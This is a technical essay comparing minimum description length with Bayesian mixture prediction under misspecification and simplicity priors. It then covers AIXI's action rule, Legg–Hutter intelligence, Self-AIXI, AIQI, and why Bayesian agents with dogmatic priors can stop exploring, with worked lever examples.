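A large total error can also be harmless. Suppose the pool contains a fair coin and a million biased ones, which land heads with probability 75%, 62.5%, 56.25% and so on, each halving the distance to 50%. All the coins have equal weight, and the fair coin is the true one. A bound in the earlier paper *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* implies that static MDL's expected total squared error is at least 11,900, while the mixture's is at most 6.9. After n flips, the proportion of heads is typically off by about 1/√n, and some coin in the pool has roughly that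 bias, so MDL may well choose it. The mixture gives that coin little weight, because hundreds of thousands of nearly fair coins fit about as well.

But MDL's squared error in this case falls like 1/n, and the total is large only because the errors continue for an astronomical number of flips. Poland and Hutter call this tolerable in practice, unlike a thousand confident mistakes in a row. They also report a later result that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution, the error falls quickly if the prior weights drop steeply enough that the sum of w(ν)^α is at most 1 for some α below 1. Weights of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on satisfy this with α = 1/2, but a million equal weights that sum to 1 don't satisfy it for any α below 1.

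Static MDL has a worse problem when a learner is judged by Bayes score. Suppose the two models are a fair coin and "always 0", with equal prior weights, and the fair coin is true. If the first flip is a 0, "always 0" has twice the posterior weight of the fair coin, so static MDL selects it and gives a 1 on the next flip a probability of zero. That flip is a 1 half the time, and the score is then minus infinity. The mixture gives that 1 a probability of 1/6 and loses 2.6 bits.

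### MDL may not settle either

Poland and Hutter construct a case in which MDL can keep switching between two hypotheses forever. The true hypothesis is a fair coin, and its only rival assigns probabilities that depend on the earlier flips. The two posterior weights approach equality but keep crossing, and with probability at least 3/4 the switching never stops. The switching does little harm to MDL's predictions, because the rival's predictions also approach 50%. MDL does settle on one hypothesis, with probability 1, if every hypothesis treats the bits as independent and never gives a bit a probability that is positive but below some fixed minimum.

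MDL can settle on a hypothesis that isn't true. Suppose "always 0" is true and has a prior weight of 1/8, while a rival with weight 7/8 gives a 1 in round t a probability of 2^(−t). The rival gives an endless run of 0s a probability of about 0.289, so it always keeps more than twice the weight of "always 0", and MDL always selects it. By round 20, the rival gives a 1 a probability of only about one in a million, so it's good enough for nearly any purpose except identifying the true hypothesis.

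### When no hypothesis is true

So far we have assumed that the pool contains the true model. Poland and Hutter warn that without this assumption MDL "can fail dramatically". Suppose the pool holds two coins, one that lands 1 with probability 10% and one that does so with probability 90%, and the second has a slightly higher prior weight. The data alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Static MDL starts with the 90% coin, and the first bit is 0. It switches to the 10% coin, and the next bit is 1. Both coins now fit the data equally well, so the prior weight switches it back to the 90% coin, and the cycle repeats. It gives the actual bit a probability of 10% every time and loses 6.64 bits every two rounds, while either coin alone loses 3.47.

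The mixture stays within about 1 bit of the better coin on this sequence because its score bound holds on every sequence, whether or not any hypothesis is true. Its total score also can't exceed that of the best hypothesis in hindsight, since an average is never larger than its largest member. With a small pool, the mixture therefore scores almost as well as the best single hypothesis, without anyone having to know in advance which one that will be.

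A "good enough" model is the hypothesis in the pool with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which loses the fewest bits per round on average. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the learner considers only 50% and 75%, the expected losses are 0.029 and 0.078 bits a flip. After 1,000 flips, the 50% hypothesis has an expected lead of 49 bits. The mixture gives it nearly all the weight, MDL selects it, and both learners keep losing 0.029 bits a flip indefinitely. A fixed blend with 3/5 of the weight on the 50% hypothesis would predict exactly 60%, but Bayes' rule doesn't keep such a blend because each update moves weight towards whichever hypothesis has scored better.

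This argument requires the differences in score to average out over time, as they do with independent flips, and one hypothesis to be closest to the truth. If the coin is fair and the learner considers only 10% and 90%, the two are equally far from the truth. Each flip multiplies or divides the odds between them by 9, so the learner swings forever between near certainty about one and near certainty about the other. An equal blend of the two would again have been exactly right, because it predicts 50%.

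In larger pools the conditions are harder to check. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* says that, under fairly broad conditions, the posterior gathers around the closest hypothesis in relative entropy even if no hypothesis is true. But *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports simulations of ordinary linear regression in which the posterior wrongly moved to models with more and more parameters as the sample grew. The models assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but in the data it varied. The paper argues that the standard theorems about learning from false models don't cover this case.

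Its remedy is to raise the probability that each hypothesis gives the data to a power η, called the learning rate. The log of a hypothesis's weight is then its log prior weight plus η times its score, up to a constant shared by all hypotheses. With η = 1/2, the learner needs twice as much data to shift its weights by the same amount. A method called SafeBayes chooses η from the data and tends to make it small when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. The simulations were encouraging, but they used the same kind of data that had exposed the problem.

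The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy can still lead to worse decisions than another hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the learner considers 45% and 90%. The expected losses are 0.065 and 0.449 bits, so the posterior concentrates on 45%. If the learner then has to guess each flip, it guesses tails and is right 40% of the time. With the 90% hypothesis, it would guess heads and be right 60% of the time. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* finds a related failure in classification. A common way to apply Bayes' rule to classifiers treats each one's mistakes as noise that is equally likely for every input. If mistakes are more common for some inputs than others, the learner can keep preferring worse classifiers.

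### Averaging over all computable worlds

The universal prior avoids most of this by including every computable world in the pool. In an online discussion of AIXI, a critic objected that nobody should want an agent that does best on average over all computable environments if that makes it do worse in ours. The critic argued that an agent starting with only a preference for short programs would have to work through an enormous number of spurious hypotheses before reaching the right one.

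One defender proposed giving the agent all our past observations. It would then do best on average over the worlds consistent with our history, which seems to be what we want. Like us, it would do badly in worlds that are improbable given that history. Another defender said that Solomonoff induction works well in this world, and that trying to allow for worlds where it fails doesn't make it worse here. He granted that the choice of universal machine might make it imperfect.

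The critic conceded that an agent with enough knowledge, in a form it could use, would make better inferences than people do, and that computable approximations work well once someone supplies a useful prior. But the critic argued that such a prior contains much more than a penalty for length, and that somebody has to put our knowledge into a form the program can connect with its own observations, which is nearly as hard as building the intelligence itself. The defender answered that we could give the program a copy of the Internet Archive as raw data, since an unfamiliar format adds only a fixed number of bits.

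The two sides were measuring different things. The defenders are right about the score in bits. Including all the other worlds adds at most K(μ) bits to the learner's loss in our world, and observations that raise our world's weight reduce how much extra loss is still possible. The ideal learner also doesn't search through hypotheses one by one, because it weighs them all at once.

The critic is right about computing time. A program that approximates the ideal by trying every program of up to 100 bits must run about 2.5 × 10^30 of them. More data rule out many of these, but only after the machine has run them. So any real learner may be unable to find a hypothesis that carries a 100-bit penalty for the ideal learner, and knowledge that shortens the search is far more useful than its effect on the score suggests.

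The critic's worry about averages would be decisive if every world had the same weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learning algorithms do equally well when their performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. For example, there are eight ways to label three images with 0 or 1. Once the learner has seen two labels, two of the eight labellings remain, and they disagree about the third image, so every algorithm is wrong about it half the time on average. Lattimore and Hutter observe that, with equal weights, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect another blue sky.

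Lattimore and Hutter show that some algorithm does better than chance if problems come from the Solomonoff prior. The labelling "all 1s" keeps at least a fixed share of the prior however many images there are. Rival labellings that match it on every label seen, and differ on only a few unseen images, have shares that shrink to zero as the number of images grows. An algorithm can therefore beat chance by answering 1 whenever all the labels it has seen are 1s. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the gain may be tiny. The result also assumes that simple problems are more common, which is the claim that someone who doubts Occam's razor wants justified.

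### Which aim supports a preference for simplicity?

Expected score under one's own prior gives no such argument. Someone who starts out confident that every long run of 1s is about to end maximises her expected score by predicting that it will. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, raise this objection to Bayesian defences of Ockham's razor in general. They consider these defences circular because a prior biased towards complexity would support the opposite conclusion.

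In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) sets out his convergentist Bayesianism, which makes it a basic requirement that a learner's beliefs converge to the truth. He then works backwards to find which priors allow this. Suppose a scientist gives probability 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and divides the other half evenly among infinitely many rivals, in which the first raven of another colour is the first, second, third and so on. Each rival's share has to be zero or infinitesimal. A thousand black ravens rule out a thousand rivals, but the combined probability of those rivals was also zero or infinitesimal. Her probability for the law therefore stays at 1/2, or infinitesimally close to it, however many black ravens she sees.

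The usual axioms of probability exclude this prior, because they require the probabilities of countably many exclusive possibilities to sum to the probability that one of them is true. Lin notes that this axiom is controversial, and he prefers to exclude the prior because it prevents convergence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had objected that a requirement about the long run doesn't constrain the short run. Lin replies that Bayes' rule links later beliefs to the prior, so a condition on later beliefs is also a condition on the prior.

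Lin's strongest example is curve fitting. A scientist wants to find an unknown curve on the interval from 0 to 1 from noisy data points, without assuming a particular form such as a straight line. She can approximate the curve with step functions that have 2^k equal pieces, where k is the level. Suppose her prior gives some weight to each level and spreads it evenly over the functions that first appear there. According to Lin's summary of a 1998 theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, her beliefs can converge to the true curve, whichever it is, only if the weights of the levels fall faster than 1/k!, which is about one in 3.6 million at level 10. A prior that treats all levels nearly equally, as many objective Bayesians would recommend, does not meet this condition.

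That is a surprisingly strong form of Occam's razor to get from convergence alone. But it concerns only how fast the weights eventually fall, so it doesn't constrain the first thousand. In the raven case, a scientist can put 99% of her prior on "the first white raven is number one million" and still converge. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson use this point to argue against defending the razor by appeal to convergence. Someone can insist on a complicated theory until a date she chooses, return to the simple one if the complications haven't appeared, and still reach the truth eventually.

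They propose judging methods by how directly they reach the truth, and in particular by how often they retract a theory. Suppose a scientist is looking for the degree of a polynomial law, and a small curvature may take any amount of data to detect. The data so far fit a straight line, but she announces that the law is quadratic. If the data go on looking straight, she must eventually retreat to "linear", or she would never converge when the law really is linear. The curvature may then show up, forcing her back to "quadratic". She has then retracted twice, while a scientist who started with "linear" would have retracted only once on the same data. In general, jumping ahead to a theory n steps more complex can lead to n + 1 retractions, when taking the theories in order would have led to n.

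The theorem compares methods that converge to the truth and never propose a theory the data have refuted. Under some conditions on the question, a method has the best worst case at every level of complexity if and only if it meets two requirements. It must either propose the uniquely simplest theory left or suspend judgement, and once it proposes a theory, it must keep it for as long as that theory remains the uniquely simplest. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the result to methods that choose theories at random, which do no better. Simplicity here depends on which effects could still turn up later, and defining it doesn't require choosing a universal machine.

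The advantage exists only in the worst case. If the curvature shows up right after the first scientist announces "quadratic", she never retracts, and the cautious scientist retracts once. The theorem also applies to learners that adopt theories, as MDL does. The mixture never adopts one, so it has nothing to retract, and counting retractions gives it no direct reason to favour simple hypotheses. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson would see that as a limitation of prediction as an aim. They point out that the number of ashtrays in a house may predict cancer well, but a model built on this would be wrong about the effect of banning ashtrays.

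None of these arguments starts from Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg doubts that it supports Occam's razor at all. On his view, any positive weights would make the universal learner converge. He argues that the theory doesn't help as advice for real learners either, because every computable predictor already prefers data that are simple by some measure of description length. "Prefer simplicity" therefore excludes no predictor until someone specifies the measure. He makes the same objection to recent attempts to explain the success of neural networks by their bias towards functions that compress well. Such a bias may be real and important, but calling it an approximation to Solomonoff's prior doesn't explain why it suits the data.

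The best answer to him is the curve-fitting theorem. His argument works for a list of hypotheses, where each can have positive prior weight. There are too many possible curves for that, so nearly all of them must have a prior weight of exactly zero, and the inequality behind the mixture's guarantees gives no useful bound for them. Whether the learner converges then depends on how the prior spreads its weight over simple and complex curves, and it must steeply favor simple ones. The problem also fixes the measure of simplicity, which is the number of pieces in a step function.

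A second reply, from MDL, is that even with a list of hypotheses, the weights matter a lot to a learner that keeps only one. The 1,023 mistakes in a row show this. These replies defend a preference for simplicity in particular learning problems, but not the claim that Sterkenburg was attacking, since Solomonoff's own pool is a list and his learner averages over all of it.

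## What AIXI maximises

The learners discussed so far only predict. AIXI predicts with the same kind of mixture, but it also chooses actions to maximise expected reward. Bayes score affects AIXI's beliefs about its environment, but AIXI doesn't choose actions to maximise that score.

### The action rule

Let a_t be the agent's action in round t and e_t the percept it then receives, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The probability that a hypothesis ν gives to a sequence of percepts, given the actions, is ν(e₁…e_n ‖ a₁…a_n). If n is the last round whose reward counts, AIXI's choice in round t is

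a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_n} Σ_{e_n} (r_t + … + r_n) · ξ(e₁…e_n ‖ a₁…a_n)

where the mixture is

ξ(e₁…e_n ‖ a₁…a_n) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…e_n ‖ a₁…a_n)

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) gives this form and an equivalent one that replaces the mixture with a sum over programs. Each program that turns the given actions into the given percepts adds 2^(−ℓ) to the sum, where ℓ is the program's length in bits.

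The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The mixture ξ gives a weight to one history, consisting of the past plus one possible future. Environments that fitted the past badly contribute little to this weight. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will know by then. The arg max at the front returns the action to take now.

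For example, an agent might have two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever always gives 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and the agent currently gives A a weight of 40% and B a weight of 60%. If only one reward counts, the left lever is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.4. If two count, pulling right first has an expected total of 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 1.16, because the agent can switch to the left lever after a reward of 0. Pulling left twice gives 1.2, so left is still better. If three count, pulling right first has an expected total of 1.92 and pulling left every time gives 1.8, so the agent tries the right lever.

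This depends on each max coming after the percepts from earlier rounds. If the agent had to fix all three actions in advance, no plan that included the right lever would be worth more than 1.6. AIXI therefore explores without a separate rule for it, whenever the expected gain in reward from the information, as calculated by the formula, is greater than the expected reward given up to get it.

Veness and colleagues let the last round n move forward with t, so that the agent always looks the same number of rounds ahead. Alternatively, the agent can count all future rewards and multiply a reward k rounds away by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 rounds carry 99% of the total weight, and with γ = 0.99 the first 459 do. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1 if every reward lies in that range. The value of a policy is the expected value of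 this scaled sum. In the lever example, trying the right lever first has a value of 0.4 + 0.36γ, which exceeds 0.6 when γ is above 5/9.

### Where Bayes score comes in

AIXI updates its weights as a passive learner does, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the latest percept. Bayes score still determines which environments AIXI gives the most weight, but the score now uses the probability of the percepts given the actions.

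The agent's own actions don't change the weights. Multiplying the probability of each history by the probability that the policy takes those actions would make no difference, because this factor is the same for every environment and cancels when the weights are rescaled. In the lever example, both environments predict a payout of 0.6 from the left lever, so an agent could pull it a thousand times and still give A a weight of 40%.

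*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that treats both actions and percepts as data drawn from the universal distribution, so the agent's actions count as evidence. A hypothesis that gave the agent's last action a probability of 90% gains 0.85 bits on one that gave it 50%, even if the two make identical predictions about percepts. Standard AIXI avoids this because it treats its actions as choices rather than as data to predict.

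Rewards are the quantity that AIXI maximises, but they are also part of the percepts, so an environment gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts them. An environment that loses a bit by mispredicting the colour of the wallpaper is penalised as much as one that loses a bit by mispredicting the reward.

AIXI chooses its actions only to maximise expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a variant of AIXI that minimises expected reward instead. If the two agents had the same prior and the same history, they would hold the same beliefs about every environment and disagree only about what to do next. AIXI also gains nothing from choosing an environment that is easy to predict, unless that environment gives more reward.

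The reward can therefore be replaced without changing how the agent learns. On *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates these agents, Aslanides writes the general version with a utility function of the percepts in place of r. This function can also depend on the agent's predictions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the mathematics for a wider class of utility functions.

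### What AIXI learns about its own policy

The bounds on prediction error carry over to agents. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of actions, the expected sum of squared errors in the mixture's predictions is at most K(μ) · ln 2. This is 69.3 for an environment with a 100-bit description. (The figure was half that for single bits because it counted only the error in the probability of a 1, whereas this one adds up the errors for all possible percepts.)

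An agent needs more than good predictions of the next percept, because its plans depend on rewards further ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that it gets them for the policy it follows. Let V(π, ν) be the value of policy π in environment ν, starting from the current history. If the agent follows π in the true environment μ, then with probability 1

V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

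The difference between the value the agent expects from its policy π and the policy's true value in the environment μ tends to zero. This is called on-policy value convergence. It requires the prior to give μ a positive weight, the rewards to be bounded and the discount weights to have a finite sum. π must also be the policy that produces the history, but it needn't be a good one.

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture gives every set of histories at least w(μ) times its true probability, as in the passive case. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that the agent's probabilities for all events in the infinite future merge with the true ones, as long as the agent keeps following π. If two distributions' probabilities for every event differ by at most ε, their expected values for any quantity between 0 and 1 also differ by at most ε. The scaled sum of rewards lies between 0 and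 1, so the two values converge as well.

An agent that predicts with the single best hypothesis, as in minimum description length, has the same guarantee. Weaker learners may need a further condition. Laplace's rule, for instance, eventually predicts any fixed number of coin flips well but not the whole infinite future. Such learners are guaranteed to learn the value of their policy if the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. A constant γ below 1 meets this condition, but discount weights of 1/t² do not. With those weights, an agent at round 1,000 places 99% of the remaining weight on about the next 99,000 rounds, and this distance grows in proportion to t.

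The theorem doesn't cover actions that the agent never takes. In the lever example, an agent that always looks two rounds ahead pulls left every time. It predicts every payout perfectly, its predictions score as well as the true environment's, and it values its own policy correctly. But it keeps expecting 0.4 from the right lever, which pays either 1 or 0.

Veness and colleagues wrote that AIXI will "rapidly learn an accurate model of the environment" and then act optimally. The error bound supports the first claim only for the actions AIXI takes. The second claim is false in general. Acting optimally in the long run requires strong asymptotic optimality, which means that the value of AIXI's policy approaches the highest value that any policy has in μ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this property was once conjectured for AIXI but fails under some universal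 priors.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

If AIXI needn't become optimal in the environment it inhabits, in what sense is it optimal at all? Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure in 2007, based on the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They used reward because it can represent almost any goal, and an average over environments because a program that wins at chess may be useless elsewhere. In the notation used here, the intelligence of a policy is

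Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

with the values taken at the start, before any data arrive. Simple environments count for more because the weights come from the universal prior.

This weighted average equals V(π, ξ), the value of π in the mixture. AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises it, so AIXI has the highest possible intelligence on this measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every environment.

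AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only under the prior it was built with. Leike and Hutter show this by leaving AIXI unchanged and scoring it under a different prior. They define an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They give this environment a weight of 99% and divide the remaining 1% among all environments according to the original prior. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is still universal. Under it, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The theorem still holds, because an AIXI built with the new prior would start with a different action.

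They also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum under a suitable universal prior.

Passive prediction is much less sensitive to the prior than AIXI is, because changing the universal machine can add only a constant number of bits to the total loss, and that constant matters less as the rounds go by. The prior's effect on an agent's value need not shrink in this way, because the value always lies between 0 and 1, discounting gives the early rounds the most weight, and one irreversible action at the start can determine nearly all of the value.

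The emphasis on early rounds also means that a computable policy can come very close to AIXI's score. With γ = 0.99, a table that lists what AIXI would do after every possible history in the first 459 rounds is within 0.01 of AIXI's score, whatever it does afterwards. (The table would be far too large to write down, and nobody could compute its entries.)

Leike and Hutter regard the priors in their examples as unnatural and would like a principled way to exclude them. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find one. He rated universal machines by how easily they can simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

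Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy ever chooses a different action from a given policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after the other action. I think they are right to conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of prior.

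### Self-AIXI

AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions in every future round. With two actions, four possible percepts and 20 rounds to plan for, the calculation has about 10^18 branches, even if the mixture is given. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own behaviour.

Self-AIXI has the usual mixture over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over policies. After each action, it multiplies the weight of every policy by the probability that policy gave to the action. So its actions have a likelihood under its model of itself, but they still don't affect its beliefs about the environment. To choose an action, it estimates the value of taking each one now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it picks the one with the highest estimate. It therefore maximises only over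 the current action, whereas AIXI also maximises over future ones.

This could work because each choice is at least as good as the one ζ predicts. As the self-model learns to predict these better choices, the estimates for earlier actions rise, and the next choice can improve on them again. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

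But a self-model can be wrong about situations that never arise. In the lever example with γ = 0.9, AIXI tries the right lever because doing so has a value of 0.724. Suppose Self-AIXI's self-model predicts with certainty that the agent will keep pulling left whatever it sees. Self-AIXI then expects that if it pulled right once, it would go straight back to the left lever, even after a payout of 1. On that assumption, trying the right lever has a value of only 0.58, so Self-AIXI pulls left, as its self-model predicted.

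The proof that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's has to exclude cases of this kind. Catt and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the policy is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that if the agent departed from its usual course for one round, its expected shortfall from the best possible value would be less than 1/γ times the usual shortfall. The increase must therefore be less than about 11% when γ is 0.9, and less than about 1% when γ is 0.99. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the assumption holds except in exotic cases.

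Kim and Lee (*A Model-Free Universal AI*, 2026) object to this assumption and remove it by making Self-AIXI act at random in a small fraction of rounds. In the lever example, the agent would eventually pull the right lever by chance and learn its reward. If the reward is 1, pulling right again is worth more than pulling left, even if the agent expects to return to the left lever afterwards. The self-model then learns from the new choices. Kim and Lee prove that, with these random actions, Self-AIXI's value eventually stays within a chosen distance ε of the best possible, provided that its two mixtures include the true environment and its own policy.

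### AIQI and the grain of truth

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, directly predicts the return of each action it could take now, without modelling the environment. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the next H rounds. A mixture of return-predictors makes these forecasts, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the predictors that gave higher probabilities to the actual returns. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

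A return over 66 rounds isn't known until those rounds are over. AIQI therefore runs N separate mixtures, each of which handles every Nth round. With N = 104, for example, the mixture that forecasts in round 1,000 learns from the returns that followed rounds 896, 792 and so on, all of which are known by then.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best possible value from the same point is eventually no larger than ε, or only negligibly larger. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI meets their conditions if it looks 66 rounds ahead, rounds returns down to the nearest thousandth, uses 104 mixtures and acts at random once in a thousand rounds. The theorem puts no bound on how long the gap takes to become this small. It also compares AIQI only with what is still achievable, so an agent that had ruined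 its prospects early on would still count as optimal.

The guarantee depends on a grain-of-truth condition. The name comes from work on repeated games by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, where a player's prior must give some weight to the strategies that the other players use. For AIQI, each mixture must include the correct return-predictor. This is harder than including the true environment, because the return after pulling a lever depends on which levers AIQI pulls next. Those choices depend on the mixture's forecasts, and the forecasts depend on which predictors are in the mixture.

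A pool containing every computable predictor may still lack one that describes the returns correctly, because the resulting mixture can be uncomputable, which can make AIQI's behaviour uncomputable too. Adding the missing predictor changes the forecasts, and so changes the behaviour that the pool has to predict.

A reflective oracle resolves this circularity. It answers questions about whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, and the program may consult the same oracle. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which meets that condition.

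*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such an oracle to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the class itself. Kim and Lee do the same for return-predictors. They let AIQI break ties between actions at random, for much the same reason that the oracle needs random answers. AIXI doesn't face this problem in an environment on its list, because it works out its future actions by maximising rather than learning to predict them.

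AIQI has a strong long-run guarantee without predicting its observations. It still predicts its returns, and the Bayes score of each return-predictor determines how much weight that predictor gets. AIXI lacks such a guarantee. AIQI's guarantee is more likely to come from its random actions than from dropping the world model, because Self-AIXI keeps its world model and gets a similar guarantee from almost the same proof once it acts at random.

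A world model still helps when an agent has to learn from someone else's behaviour. Suppose that each day a person either collects a reward of 0.5 or enters a room with two buttons, where one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Both agents learn from records of someone who often enters the room but presses the rewarding button only one time in ten. If we ignore later days, AIQI learns that entering the room brings an average reward of 0.1, so it prefers the 0.5. AIXI learns what each button does, so it would enter the room and press the rewarding one.

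Kim and Lee prove that the difference between AIXI and AIQI is general. Hutter had shown that if any policy can learn to act optimally throughout a class of environments from the history that another policy produces, then AIXI can too. Kim and Lee construct cases where such a policy exists but AIQI doesn't even come within a small ε of the best value. If AIQI were in control, it would press the button that gives reward whenever it was in the room, and its estimate of the room's value would rise.

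## Why good predictions do not ensure enough exploration

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in every round. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. With probability p, the second always gives a reward of 1, and otherwise it always gives 0. The agent has never tried the second action, but a single try would show it which is the case.

If the new action pays 1, the agent gains 0.5 in the round when it first tries it and in every later round. With discount factor γ, these gains add up to 0.5/(1 − γ). If the new action pays 0, the agent loses 0.5 once and goes back to the old action. Trying is worthwhile if

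p · 0.5/(1 − γ) > (1 − p) · 0.5

The odds p/(1 − p) must therefore exceed 1 − γ, or equivalently, p must exceed (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is 1/2 when γ is 0, 1/11 when γ is 0.9 and 1/101 when γ is 0.99.

At p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the agent expects to gain 0.25 and lose 0.475 by trying the new action, so it takes the old one. It learns nothing about the new action this way, so its beliefs stay the same and it makes the same choice every round. If the new action actually pays 1, the agent gets 0.5 less per round than it could, forever. It still predicts every reward it receives with certainty, so its total Bayes score is 0, the highest possible.

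Suppose a passive predictor with the same beliefs as the agent saw the new action give a reward of 1. It would lose log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and then predict perfectly. The agent never loses those 4.3 bits because it never makes the observation that would correct its beliefs.

A more patient agent will try a new action at lower odds of reward, but there is still a threshold below which it won't. Under the universal prior, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its odds. If "the new action gives reward 1" takes seven more bits to describe than "the new action gives reward 0", the odds are 1 to 128, and an agent with γ = 0.99 won't try the action. At γ = 0.999, a difference of ten bits is enough to stop it.

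### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can do so, even if all the environments are deterministic. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration against reward in a principled way.

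On-policy value convergence helps to explain the result. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent now thinks the new action's reward might change over time, so one try no longer settles what it pays. In fact the new action always pays 0, and the agent correctly expects the old action to keep paying 0.5. It will take the new action only as part of a plan that it values at 0.5 or more. Any such plan earns nothing in the current round, so its true value is at most 0.45, and the agent must be overvaluing it by at least 0.05. The difference between the expected and true values of the agent's own plan tends to zero, so the agent never takes the new action after some round T.

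A second environment is the same until round T, but from then on the new action gives a reward of 1. The agent receives the same rewards in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. In the second, it therefore gets 0.5 less than it could in every round after T. The convergence theorem still holds there, because the agent is right about the value of the actions it takes.

### A prior that forbids exploration

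Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, such as always pulling the left lever. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that produces percepts exactly as ξ does for as long as the agent's actions agree with π. After the first action that π would not have taken, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then define a new mixture

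ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small number, say 0.01. This mixture is still universal, and Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic.

While the agent follows π, the environment ν and the mixture ξ give every percept the same probability. Their Bayes scores therefore stay equal, and the posterior weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. If the agent departs from π, it expects hell with that probability and a value of at most 1 otherwise, so the expected value of departing is at most 0.0099. The agent's expected value for following π is the same as under ξ, so it keeps to π as long as that value is above 0.01.

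An agent with this prior could keep getting a reward of 0.02 per round when another lever would give it 1. This problem can't be detected from the agent's score, because ξ′ and ξ make identical predictions as long as the agent obeys, so a learner without the dogma that watched the same actions would get exactly the same score.

Leike and Hutter apply the construction to several standard problems. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right has an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing gets 1/2. A dogmatic AIXI can stick to the worse policy. It can also get stuck pulling any lever, or repeating any loop of states, that gives a nonzero expected reward.

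The dogmatic prior can also bring AIXI's Legg–Hutter intelligence arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, even if the prior used for scoring stays the same. This happens when π is very bad and ε is small enough that AIXI copies π through all the early rounds that matter.

A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that maximizes reward over only its first m rounds. Suppose there are two actions. The new universal machine reads m extra random bits before each program, and in round k it passes the program the agent's action if the kth bit is 0 and the other action if it is 1. The program is therefore equally likely to receive either action, whichever one the agent picks. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

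Some environments rule out these failures. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the process is also ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to any state, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal in the long run, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still achievable tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter also define a weak version, which requires only that the average gap over the first n rounds tends to zero as n grows.

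The weak standard lets an agent make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. For example, an agent with a fixed γ could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. That is 1,000 of the first million rounds, and the share keeps falling.

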